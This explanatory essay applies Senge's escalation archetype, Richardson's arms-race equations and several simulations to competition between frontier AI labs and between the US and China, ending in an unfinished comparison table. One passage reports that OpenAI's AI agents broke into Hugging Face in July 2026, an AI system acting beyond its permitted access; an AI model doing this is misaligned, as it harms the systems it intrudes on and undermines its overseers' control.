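# The escalation archetype from systems thinking, applied to AI arms races

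## The escalation archetype in Senge's The Fifth Discipline

The escalation archetype is a pattern in which two rivals respond to each other's gains and push the rivalry further than either wanted. Peter Senge, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described it in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), a book about how organisations learn. His main example was the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and his lesser examples ranged from price wars to failing marriages. At first sight, competition between frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, looks like another case, as does competition in AI between states.

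### Loops, delays and archetypes

Senge took his vocabulary from system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester began at MIT for explaining behaviour over time by feedback loops, accumulations and delays. In a feedback loop, an action changes something, and that change then affects the next action.

Senge uses a shower to illustrate balancing loops and delays. A bather who finds the water too cold turns up the hot tap, then turns it less as the water nears the right temperature. This is a balancing loop, a circle of causes that closes the gap between a goal and the actual state. If the hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, the bather feels no change at first, turns the tap further, gets scalded, then turns it back too far and gets cold. Those ten seconds are a delay, the time between an action and its visible effect. The more sharply the bather turns the tap, the longer the water takes to settle.

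A second bather next door shares the same narrow hot pipe. When the first opens the hot tap, less hot water reaches the second, who opens their own hot tap wider, which cools the first shower again. Each bather's response is a sensible balancing loop, but the shared pipe connects the two into a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. The escalation stops when both taps are fully open and neither bather is much better off than at the start.

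A systems archetype is a recurring combination of loops that produces the same kind of behaviour in many settings. The two showers are an example of the archetype Senge named escalation, in which two balancing loops, one for each rival, together form one reinforcing loop.

The archetypes existed well before Senge's book made them popular. *Systems Archetype Basics* (Kim and Anderson, 1998) traces them to the 1960s and 1970s, when Forrester, Dennis Meadows, Donella Meadows and others noticed that a few structures kept recurring. In the 1980s Michael Goodman, Charles Kiefer, Jennifer Kemeny and Senge described and catalogued these structures as "systems templates", partly from notes by John Sterman, and Senge renamed them for the book. Senge himself names Kemeny, Kiefer and Goodman, all of the firm Innovation Associates, as the original developers in a note to *The Leader's New Work*, his article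 in MIT Sloan Management Review from the same year as the book. He took his way of introducing loops from a 1982 article by Donella Meadows, who lists him in *Thinking in Systems* among her teachers and the students who became her teachers.

The archetypes' origins in modelling and workshops for managers affect how far we can rely on them. Senge presents them as patterns to recognise, like plots in fiction. He illustrates escalation with cases but does not count how many rivalries follow the pattern and how many die down.

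### Senge's entry on escalation

In Appendix 2 of the book, Senge presents each archetype in the same format, with a description, an early warning, a management principle, a business story and further examples.

Senge describes escalation as starting with two people or organisations who each see their welfare as depending on a relative advantage over the other. When one gets ahead, the other feels more threatened and acts more aggressively to regain its advantage, which threatens the first and makes it more aggressive too. Each party often sees its own aggression as defensive, and the build-up goes far beyond what either wanted. The early warning sign is the thought that "if our opponent would only slow down", we could stop fighting and get on with other things. Both parties can sincerely think this at the same time.

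In the business story, a company designs a stroller that carries three toddlers but is light enough to travel with, and families with several small children buy it at once. A competitor brings out a similar product almost immediately. Several years later the first company, jealous of its competitor's market share, cuts its price by 20 percent. The competitor's sales fall, so it cuts its price too. The first company still wants more share and cuts again, and the competitor reluctantly follows, although its profits are already suffering. After a few more years both companies are barely breaking even, and the triple stroller may not survive.

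The story doesn't quite fit the description above it. The competitor is defending itself, but the first company starts the price war out of jealousy and continues it out of ambition. So escalation can also arise when rivals measure themselves against each other and want to come out ahead, even if they aren't both frightened and misreading each other. Senge's word is "advantage", and only one company can be ahead at a time, so if each insists on a lead rather than parity, at least one always has a reason to act.

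The yardstick the rivals use also matters. *Escalation*, an article by Daniel Kim in the newsletter The Systems Thinker, gives the example of Texas Instruments, which let price become the yardstick even though its home computer was technically superior to Commodore's. Kim and Anderson's 1998 workbook adds that Commodore's machine was much cheaper to make. Texas Instruments eventually wrote off its whole personal computer business at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

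Senge's other examples include advertising wars, gang warfare, the growing use of lawyers to settle disputes, and budget requests that each department inflates because the others do. His management principle includes two remedies. The parties can look for a way for both to "win", or at least achieve their objectives. Or one party can reverse the spiral alone, through conspicuously peaceful moves that make the other feel less threatened.

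### The arms race as a circle

The appendix mentions the arms race only briefly because Senge has already used it to open chapter 5, which introduces systems thinking as a whole. He wrote there that the two powers had been racing for forty years to see "who could get fastest to where no one wanted to go". He said he had never met anyone who favoured the race, and that even people who thought it necessary, or who profited from it, would admit in quieter moments that they wished it were not necessary.

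Senge traced the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union to a way of thinking that both governments shared. The American government reasoned that Soviet arms threatened Americans, so the United States had to build arms. The Soviet government reasoned that American arms threatened the Soviet Union, so it had to build arms too. Each saw a straight line from the enemy's arms to its own need for defence. But the arms that each built in response were the threat that the other was responding to, so the two lines formed a circle. Each government answered the latest threat in the short run, but both became less secure over the long run.

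Both governments employed many systems analysts, who studied the other side's arsenal and simulated attack and counterattack on computers. Senge argues that this didn't help because their tools were suited to what he called detail complexity, which means a great many variables. The arms race was a case of dynamic complexity, in which an action has one effect now and a different one later, or one effect in Washington and a different one in Moscow.

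In Senge's account, each government could take as long as five years to respond to a new weapon from the other, because it had to gather intelligence and then design and deploy a weapon of its own. During those years the government that had moved first saw itself as ahead, and Senge argued that this temporary advantage kept the race going. If each could respond instantly, the incentive to keep building would be "nil". That is right for arms that a government buys to get ahead, but it overstates the case for anything a party wants for its own sake. If rivals matched a frontier lab's every model on the day of release, the lab would have no lead to gain, but it would still have customers who want better models.

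When each side tells the story as a straight line, it says the other started it. Senge describes a circle, which has no start, so he calls the search for scapegoats "a blind alley". In his view, everyone in the circle shares responsibility for the problems it generates, even if some have far more power than others to change it.

The loops don't fully support this claim. They explain why a race continues once it is under way, but not who began it, which evidence can sometimes settle. Kim's account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 starts with the Soviet Union building missile sites after repeated public assurances that it would not. Kim and Anderson tell readers diagramming an escalation to work out whose actions set it off. Senge's point still holds in a more limited, practical sense, because a party that has correctly identified the culprit is still inside the loop, and its next response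 will still provoke another from the other side.

Senge conceded that many other things in world politics influenced the two powers besides their reactions to each other. In the revised edition of 2006, he replaced the arms race with the "war on terror" and left much of the surrounding argument unchanged, which made it clearer how loosely he was willing to use the circle. In the new example, American military action drives recruitment to terrorist groups, attacks follow, and Americans see a need for more military action. This is a reinforcing loop, but by the appendix's own description it is a doubtful case of escalation, because the United States and al-Qaeda were not comparing themselves on a common measure and neither wanted to be ahead of the other in the way the stroller companies did. Almost any conflict can easily be drawn as a circle of mutual threat, so identifying escalation requires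 checking whether each side is measuring itself against the other.

### The figure-eight diagram

Kim based his version of the structure on Senge's. The Systems Thinker shows it as a figure eight, with one rival's balancing loop on each side and that relative measure at the crossing. Every arrow has a letter, "s" if the two things it connects move in the same direction and "o" if they move in opposite directions.

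Let the rivals be two frontier labs, Lab A and Lab B. Where Kim has each party's "activity", put what the lab spends on training new models. Its "result" is the capability of its best model. The measure at the crossing is Lab A's lead over Lab B, which is negative when Lab A is behind. The "threat" is the fear, among the people who run a lab, of losing customers, investors and researchers to the other one. Starting from Lab A's spending, the full path round the eight has these links:

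| Link | A rise in... | brings... | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lab A's spending | a more capable model at Lab A | same |
| 2 | capability of Lab A's model | a larger lead for Lab A | same |
| 3 | Lab A's lead | more fear at Lab B | same |
| 4 | fear at Lab B | more spending by Lab B | same |
| 5 | Lab B's spending | a more capable model at Lab B | same |
| 6 | capability of Lab B's model | a smaller lead for Lab A | opposite |
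| 7 | Lab A's lead | less fear at Lab A | opposite |
| 8 | fear at Lab A | more spending by Lab A | same |

Lab A's own loop consists of links 1, 2, 7 and 8. When the lab spends more, its model improves, its lead grows, its managers' fear subsides, and spending eases off. The loop is balancing because it has one opposite-direction link, between the lead and the fear, so an increase in spending eventually leads to a decrease. From inside Lab A, nothing seems out of control, because the lab is responding to a problem and the response works.

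Lab B's loop consists of links 3 to 6. When Lab A's lead grows, Lab B's managers worry and spend more, their model improves, and Lab A's lead shrinks. This loop also has a single opposite-direction link, between Lab B's model and Lab A's lead, so it too is balancing.

The full circuit runs through all eight links and passes the crossing twice. Suppose Lab A raises its spending. Its lead grows, so Lab B becomes more fearful and spends more, and Lab B's model improves. This reduces Lab A's lead, which is the first reversal. The smaller lead raises fear at Lab A, which is the second reversal, and Lab A spends more. The two reversals cancel out, so the original increase leads to a further increase and the circuit is reinforcing. In general, a loop is balancing if it has an odd number of opposite-direction links and reinforcing if it has an even number.

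Kim and Anderson also redraw the figure eight as a single ring. They replace the one measure at the crossing with two, Lab A's position relative to Lab B and Lab B's position relative to Lab A. The ring has eight links, and in each one the first variable moves the second in the same direction. Because it has zero reversals, an even number, the ring is reinforcing, like the circuit it came from.

One trip around the loop takes seconds in a quarrel, perhaps a day or a week in a price war, and years in an arms race. It can also start early, because, as Kim and Anderson point out, people who expect a move will prepare their second and third replies before the rival has made its first. Lab B might begin an expensive training run because it expects a new model from Lab A, and when Lab A's managers hear of the run, they will see a real threat. The letters on the arrows show the direction of each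 response but not its size, so they don't determine how far the spending goes. If each lab answers the other's increases with smaller ones, spending can level off in the same figure eight.

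## The conditions under which two rivals escalate

Simple arithmetic can separate rivals in the figure eight who race from those who settle. We can give each party a target ratio, which is the level it wants as a multiple of its rival's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 1.2 means a 20 percent lead. Governments have sometimes adopted such ratios openly. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined (Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

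A party may also have an own demand, the part of its desired level that does not depend on the rival, such as what a frontier lab builds for its customers. So:

A's desired level = A's target ratio × B's level + A's own demand

B's desired level has the same form. Every year, each party closes a fixed share of the gap between its current and desired levels.

### Where the dividing line falls

Suppose A adds one extra unit. B's target then rises by B's target ratio, and A's target rises in response by the product of the two ratios. If that product is above 1, each round adds more than the last and the levels grow without limit. If it is below 1, the additions shrink and the levels settle. The share of the gap that the parties close each year affects how fast the levels grow or settle, but not which they do.

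In one illustrative case, neither party has demand of its own, both start at 100, and each closes half the gap every year. Nobody has fitted these numbers to a real rivalry.

| Target ratios | Product | Year 1 (A, B) | Year 2 (A, B) | Year 3 (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 1.2 | 1.44 | 110, 110 | 121, 121 | 133.1, 133.1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| A 1.2, B 0.8 | 0.96 | 110, 90 | 109, 89 | 107.9, 88.1 |

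If A and B both start at 100 and each wants a 20 percent lead, each aims for 120 in the first year and reaches 110. Both levels then keep growing by 10 percent a year, and neither party is ever ahead. If A wants to be 20 percent above B, and B accepts being 20 percent below A, A gets roughly the lead it wants within a year, and afterwards both levels fall by about 1 percent a year.

A race can occur even if only one party wants a lead. If A wants 1.5 times B's level and B is content with 0.8 times A's, both levels grow without limit because the product of the two ratios, 1.2, is greater than 1.

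If both sides want parity and each also wants 40 units for its own purposes, both levels rise by 20 a year indefinitely. If each side instead wants 0.8 times its rival's level plus the same 40 units, the levels settle at 200, which is five times what either would want without a rival. At 0.9 they settle at 400. So a rivalry that stops escalating can still be very expensive for both sides.

Escalation happens more easily with more than two parties. Smith notes that three countries can race even if each pair, left alone, would settle at stable levels. Suppose each of three parties wants 60 percent of the other two's combined level. If all three are at 100, each wants 120. If there were only two, each would want 60 and would cut back.

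### Misperception and delay

Parties respond to what they believe about a rival, which may be wrong. Suppose both want only parity, but each overestimates the other by 20 percent. Each has 100 but believes the other has 120, so it aims for 120 and reaches 110 after a year. The levels then rise to 121 and 133.1, as they do when both want a 20 percent lead, but only if the error persists. Parties that correct their estimates after the first year stay at 110. With a persistent 20 percent overestimate, even two parties that would each be content with 90 percent of the other's level will race, because each aims for 1.08 times the other's actual level (0.9 times 1.2).

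Kim's account of delays in The Systems Thinker suggests why rivals keep overestimating each other. In his invented example, BigCo runs more promotions and may prolong them while it waits for the extra sales to appear. LilCo stays complacent until it finds it has fallen well behind, then rushes to catch up. BigCo mistakes this for an attempt to escalate, assumes it will continue, and responds to a bigger threat than the one it faces. Kim thinks the worst delay may be the one between a change in the rivals' relative position and the feeling of threat, because it leads each side to overestimate the effect of the other's activity.

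He divides the process into three stages. In tit-for-tat, the rivals answer each other's moves. In raising the stakes, each extrapolates too far from the other's past moves and responds to that projection. In all-out escalation, the rivals no longer wait for results, because delays have caught both off guard before. They act on inflated projections, faster and faster, "until something devastating happens".

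Parties with fixed target ratios end up growing by the same percentage every year, so they can't reproduce the acceleration in Kim's last stage. Growth can accelerate if each party instead tries to match the level it projects the other will reach. Suppose both want parity, both grew by 10 percent last year, and each expects the other to keep growing at its latest rate. If they look one year ahead and close half the gap each year, growth falls to 5 percent and then 2.5, and the race dies out. If they look three years ahead and still close half the gap, growth rises to 17 percent and then 29. A government whose weapons take three years to build has good reason to look three years ahead, so long lead times can turn tit-for-tat into all-out escalation between parties that only want parity.

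### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model, which became widely known only after his death, has one equation for each side:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms, ky and lx, are how much each side builds in response to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, −ax and −by, are how much the expense of each side's existing arms slows its buildup. The grievance terms, g and h, are constants, positive for a dissatisfied side and negative for a contented one. The equilibrium is stable if ab is greater than kl, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction, and unstable if kl is greater.

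The target-ratio model is a special case of these equations. If each side closes a share c of its gap per year, A's level changes at a rate of c × (A's target ratio × y + A's own demand − x). So k is c times A's target ratio, a is c, and g is c times A's own demand. The same goes for B. Richardson's condition ab > kl then becomes c² > c² × the product of the target ratios, so that product must be below 1. Richardson's model is continuous rather than yearly, but the dividing line is the same. The coefficient a is a speed of adjustment here, whereas Richardson meant it as exhaustion. Smith lists both as possible readings, along with bureaucratic inertia, and notes that the equation has the same form in each case.

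A Florida State University lecture, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, describes how two contented rivals can still race when reaction outweighs fatigue. In the example, each side wants 1.2 times the other's arms, minus 20. If both start at 100, they stay there. If both start at 110, each wants 112 and they race upwards, while if both start at 90, each wants 88 and they disarm. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was really defensiveness.

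The lecture also gives a variant in which each side reacts to the difference between the rival's arms and its own, while fatigue works as before. This version always settles, because trying to close the difference amounts to a target ratio of 1, and fatigue lowers that ratio below 1 for both sides. Richardson considered the variant an inadequate description of nations because arms races do occur. The variant also means that Senge's condition, in which each party measures itself against the other, isn't enough for runaway escalation. At least one party must also want a lead or overestimate its rival, by enough to outweigh fatigue.

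Richardson tested the main model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. Their combined spending rose from £199 million to £289 million. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points lay close to a straight line, as the equations require if the two alliances are alike. On that line, the increase fell to zero at a total of about £195 million, which he took as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset.

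This evidence is weaker than it looks. The plot has only four points. Richardson also added the two alliances together, so it can't show that either was responding to the other. Smith adds, more generally, that purely domestic pressures in each country, or a threat from a third, can produce the same exponential growth. He reports that most surveys of the later research find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

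Delay can make the equilibrium unstable even when ab is greater than kl. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models each side as responding to both sides' arms as they stood some time earlier. Past a critical delay, the levels oscillate around the equilibrium instead of returning to it, and a longer delay never restores stability. If both target ratios are 0.8 and each side closes its gap at a rate of half per year, the critical delay is about 21 months by the paper's formula. Past that point, the lead swings from one side to the other, as the hot water does in Senge's two showers.

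The result depends on each side being late in responding to its own arms as well as the rival's. A government responds late to its own arms if it ignores weapons it has ordered but not yet received. If each side is late only in responding to the rival's arms, no delay can destabilize an equilibrium in which ab is greater than kl.

### What the linear model leaves out

The equations don't limit what a party can spend. At 10 percent growth a year, levels double every seven years and a little over. In practice, one party eventually reaches its budget limit, and that can stop both. If both want a 20 percent lead but A can't go above 200, B builds up to 240 and stops.

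The responses are also proportional, so a small change always brings a small response. A government might instead ignore its rival's arms until the build-up crosses some threshold, then respond all at once. A rivalry with responses like this can have more than one equilibrium, and which one it reaches depends on where it started. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that weapons technologies with increasing returns to scale can also produce several equilibria.

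The parties in the model have no strategy or foresight either. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Two parties with target ratios of 1.2 will chase a lead for ever without noticing that neither can get it. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticises Richardson models for containing no choices. In his own model, states decide in each period whether to build weapons and whether to attack. In one outcome, foresight stops the race between two equal states, but only after they have armed to the first level at which a sudden extra build-up would no longer give either enough of an advantage.

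### The TNO simulation

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) expands the escalation archetype into a much larger system dynamics model, in which two fictitious nations build autonomous military systems such as drones. Wilmes developed the model at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) presents the results.

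Nation A starts out richer than Nation B, with more and better systems, but B's economy generally grows faster. A also insists on more human control over its systems, which in the model means more operators for each one and longer training. Each nation estimates the other's stock, with an error of up to 25 percent either way, and multiplies it by a "desired margin of superiority", which works like a target ratio but changes during the run. A nation wants a larger margin if the rival's systems are more effective than its own. The margin also depends on the rival's personnel and other forces. New systems arrive only after delays for authorisation and procurement.

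Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times, simulating 30 years each time. They drew starting stocks, growth rates, delays and errors from wide ranges. They counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent within five years. The winner was the nation with the stronger autonomous fleet at the end, measured as the number of systems times their average effectiveness.

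They also tested policies. In one scenario, both nations cap autonomy at the level where a system carries out its own suggestions only after a human approves them. In another, A obstructs B by restricting B's funding and its access to critical components and skilled scientists. In the last, B does the same to A in return.

| Scenario | Runs with an arms race | Races that A wins | Runs without a race that A wins |
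| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| A obstructs B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | none occur | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that most runs lead to arms races, but in their results around 40 percent do. In about four-fifths of those races, both nations raised their spending fast enough to qualify.

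The weaker nation, B, starts with fewer systems and closes the gap through quality. In the runs that become races, its systems gain autonomy quickly. A isn't much concerned about B's numbers while A's own systems are clearly better. When B matches or overtakes it in quality, A starts buying many more systems, and B does the same. So a rival's gains on one relative measure can set off a race on another. The cap on autonomy also leaves the nations to compete on numbers, which works badly for A because B spends less on operators and can buy more systems for the same money.

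Part of this finding comes from the way Wilmes set up the model. The speed of technological progress has the same range for both nations, so B's technology will advance faster than A's in many runs by chance. AI also improves at the same pace whether or not the nations race, so the model leaves out any loop in which racing speeds up research. Obstruction always succeeds and carries no penalty, so the low race counts in those scenarios are unsurprising.

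The 40 percent is the share of sampled combinations of settings that produce a race, not the probability of a race. Many of those combinations are also implausible. Wilmes reports in the thesis that a nation spends more than 46 percent of its GDP on defence in about 29 percent of all runs, and that all of these runs count as races. Only about 11 percent of runs therefore produce a race with less extreme spending.

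Races were more common when both nations were quick to change their desired margins, and Wilmes and van Waas suggest that slower reactions would prevent some of them. Their definition of a race may partly explain this pattern. In the target-ratio example, two parties that each want a 20 percent lead and close half the gap each year grow by 61 percent in five years, which would count as a race. If they close only a quarter of it each year, they grow by 28 percent, which wouldn't count, even though their levels also keep growing without limit.

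## How well the loop describes rivalry between AI labs and between states

Few published works apply Senge's archetype to AI by name, and Wilmes's simulation for TNO is the clearest case. Most writers describe the same structure in other words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, calls it "race dynamics" and a collective action problem, in which companies all invest less in safety than they would prefer yet still hold similar positions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a term from game theory, and scholars of international relations speak of a security dilemma. These terms explain why nobody wants to stop first. Applying the archetype also requires specifying what each party compares and how late it finds out.

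### The parts of the loop

| Part of the loop | Frontier labs | United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | The two governments, with the labs, chipmakers and armed forces on each side |
| What is under threat | Customers, investment, staff | Military security, economic strength |
| Relative measure | Benchmark rank, release date, market share, computing power | Model capability, computing power, military use |
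| Main delays | Months to train and test a model, years to build a data centre | Years to build data centres and chip factories and to train staff |

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates that data-centre projects take 1.25 to 5.5 years and chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5. A lab that orders a data centre today is therefore responding to the models it expects its rivals to have in a few years. In the target-ratio arithmetic, looking that far ahead made growth accelerate even though both parties wanted only parity.

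It is less clear what the states are comparing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long. The two countries have been close on model performance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a gap that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Ranking them by computing power or by military use, which outsiders can hardly observe, could give a different result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government may reach its own view of who is ahead. If each watches a measure on which it trails, both will think they are behind, and they can race even if both only want parity.

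### The AI sovereignty model

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come closest to drawing this loop for states. They define AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Their system dynamics model is a causal diagram without numbers, which builds up from a server cabinet to a data centre and then to a nation. They assume that a nation's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity.

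Within each nation, the main structure is another archetype, growth and underinvestment. AI use grows until chips, electricity, water or skilled staff run short. The shortage prompts investment, but new capacity arrives late, and if the shortage lasts, demand falls. Each input has its own delay, so AI growth in a country with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of electricity. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect growth to start fast, slow down and level off.

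Clancy and Naugle write that arms races might follow if governments start to base decisions on an adversary's relative AI power. In their model, each government then works to ease its own shortages because the other is doing so. This is Senge's figure eight with two additions. Physical limits cap the growth, and each government can also reduce the other's capability, for example through cyberattacks, economic pressure or strikes on data centres. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

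A government that catches up by damaging its rival still gives the rival a reason to respond. Hostility can therefore escalate while both sides end up with less AI. The TNO simulation would not have counted this as an arms race, because it counted only rises in defence spending.

Clancy and Naugle plan to turn the diagram into a simulation. Until then, the diagram can't show how likely an arms race is. Determining whether relative power drives decisions requires evidence from outside the model.

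### Evidence that one side acts because of the other

American officials and companies often cite competition with China as a reason to spend more on AI and not to regulate or slow it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the government, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general human-level abilities. When labs began calling for a slowdown in 2026, a Treasury official replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging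 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

These statements are better evidence of which arguments persuade people in Washington than of why anyone acted. A company that would oppose regulation anyway gains a patriotic argument by mentioning China, and Abiri thinks the argument survives largely because it serves companies and politicians. Some decisions also fit the stated motive badly. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and it allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared above all about its lead would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up, unless it thought the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

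The evidence for China's half of the loop is even weaker. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from US-associated actors. China could still be competing hard in other areas, such as industrial or military use. Rendall and colleagues also warn that if the American government acts on an exaggerated picture of China, it may give China a real reason to race.

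Labs have written reactions to rivals into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. The clauses show that both labs expected a rival's behaviour to affect their own, but not that either has lowered a safeguard for this reason.

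In September 2026 one AI lab matched another's move towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The same weekend, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI, also agreed with Amodei, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026).

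OpenAI was openly following a rival here, but it also had its own reasons. That July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Amodei gives the same incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so both men may have been responding to it more than to each other. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Giving evaluators access also doesn't slow development by itself.

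### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires nations of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace considered real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year normal and growth above 10 percent typical of a race.

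Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable and in competition, but he thinks the spending is far too small for an arms race. He cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

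The escalation archetype doesn't depend on any of this, since it requires only that rivals measure themselves against each other. The 2020 budget figure is also a weak test of Wallace's definition, both because it is old and because it gives AI's share of US defence spending, 0.7 percent, while Wallace's criterion is growth. If the United States had doubled its military spending on AI the following year, its total defence spending would have risen by only 0.7 percent. A race confined to AI could therefore be under way without showing up in the total.

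Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. In his main example, a clear case of escalation, one military automates to act faster than its adversary, and the adversary automates to keep up. Neither gains an advantage, but both lose some human control over the fighting. The militaries compete on relative speed, and Scharre grants that this resembles what biologists call an arms race.

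### Growth that needs no rival

Labs might also be growing mainly for reasons that have little to do with their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses money, noting that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion, and has just had two profitable quarters in a row.

AI is also speeding up its own development. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's figures that its model Claude accounts for more than 80 percent of code contributions, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A lab without rivals would still want customers, and its models would still speed up its research, so on this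 view most of the growth comes from each lab's own demand rather than from rivalry.

Rushed development and reduced testing can have causes other than a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

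But a lab's profit depends only partly on customers it can win without taking them from rivals. It also depends on market share, which a lab can gain only if others lose it. Karpf himself describes the companies as racing "to win market share and attract investor cash", and investors compare labs when deciding which to fund.

Reaction to a rival can also multiply growth that began with profit. In the earlier example where both levels settled at 200, each side's own demand started the growth, but reaction to the other side supplied four-fifths of the final level.

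AI that speeds up research lets labs close gaps faster. In the target-ratio model, this changes the pace of a race but not whether there is one. Faster research could still make labs want larger leads, because a head start of a few months is worth more when models improve faster.

### Success to the successful

Senge describes a separate archetype, "success to the successful", in which two activities compete for a limited resource. The one that does better gets more of the resource and so does better still, while the other gets too little. The gap between them therefore widens, unlike in escalation, where both rivals increase their efforts in response to each other.

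Sytsma's RAND model works this way, with a leading and a following economic bloc in place of labs. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware and capital. Better AI is easier to deploy, wider deployment teaches the leader how to improve it, and the extra income buys more hardware. Meanwhile, the gaps tend to fade as knowledge spreads. Without hardware, capital and the leader's initial head start, the core of the model is:

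Change in quality gap = β × deployment gap − a × quality gap

Change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap − b × deployment gap

Here β is how strongly deployment improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases deployment, and a and b are the rates at which the two gaps fade. If a and b are positive, the lead grows without limit when βρ exceeds ab. This has the same form as Richardson's condition for a runaway arms race, but his reaction terms link two rivals, while β and ρ link two advantages of the same leader.

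In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and the gaps fade at a rate, a, of 0.2. The lead grows because βρ (0.81) is greater than a² (0.04). In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and a is 0.25, so βρ (0.005) is less than a² (0.0625) and the lead disappears. If AI improves itself, a becomes negative because a gap in quality causes the gap to widen further, and the leader pulls away even if β and ρ are small.

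Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn from wide ranges. The gap kept growing in about 80 percent of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap. But self-improvement always makes the gap grow in this model, and five-eighths of the range Sytsma used for the rate at which quality fades implies self-improvement. Most of the 80 percent therefore follows from the choice of range. The equations also have no term for fear, so falling behind doesn't lead a follower to invest more unless Sytsma adds an intervention by hand. The model therefore can't show whether such a reaction would close the gap.

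Leads in AI have not simply compounded so far. Chinese developers have closed most of the measured performance gap with American ones, and according to Karpf, Anthropic is now beating OpenAI "at its own game". Leads in income and computing power could still compound while models perform similarly, and Anthropic's new profits could help fund such a lead.

### What would tell the explanations apart

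All three explanations predict growth, so growth alone doesn't show which is right. They differ on what one party will do when its rival slows down for its own reasons.

| Explanation | Response when a rival slows | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | Slows too, after a delay | Opens, then stops widening |
| Own demand | Carries on as before | Keeps widening |
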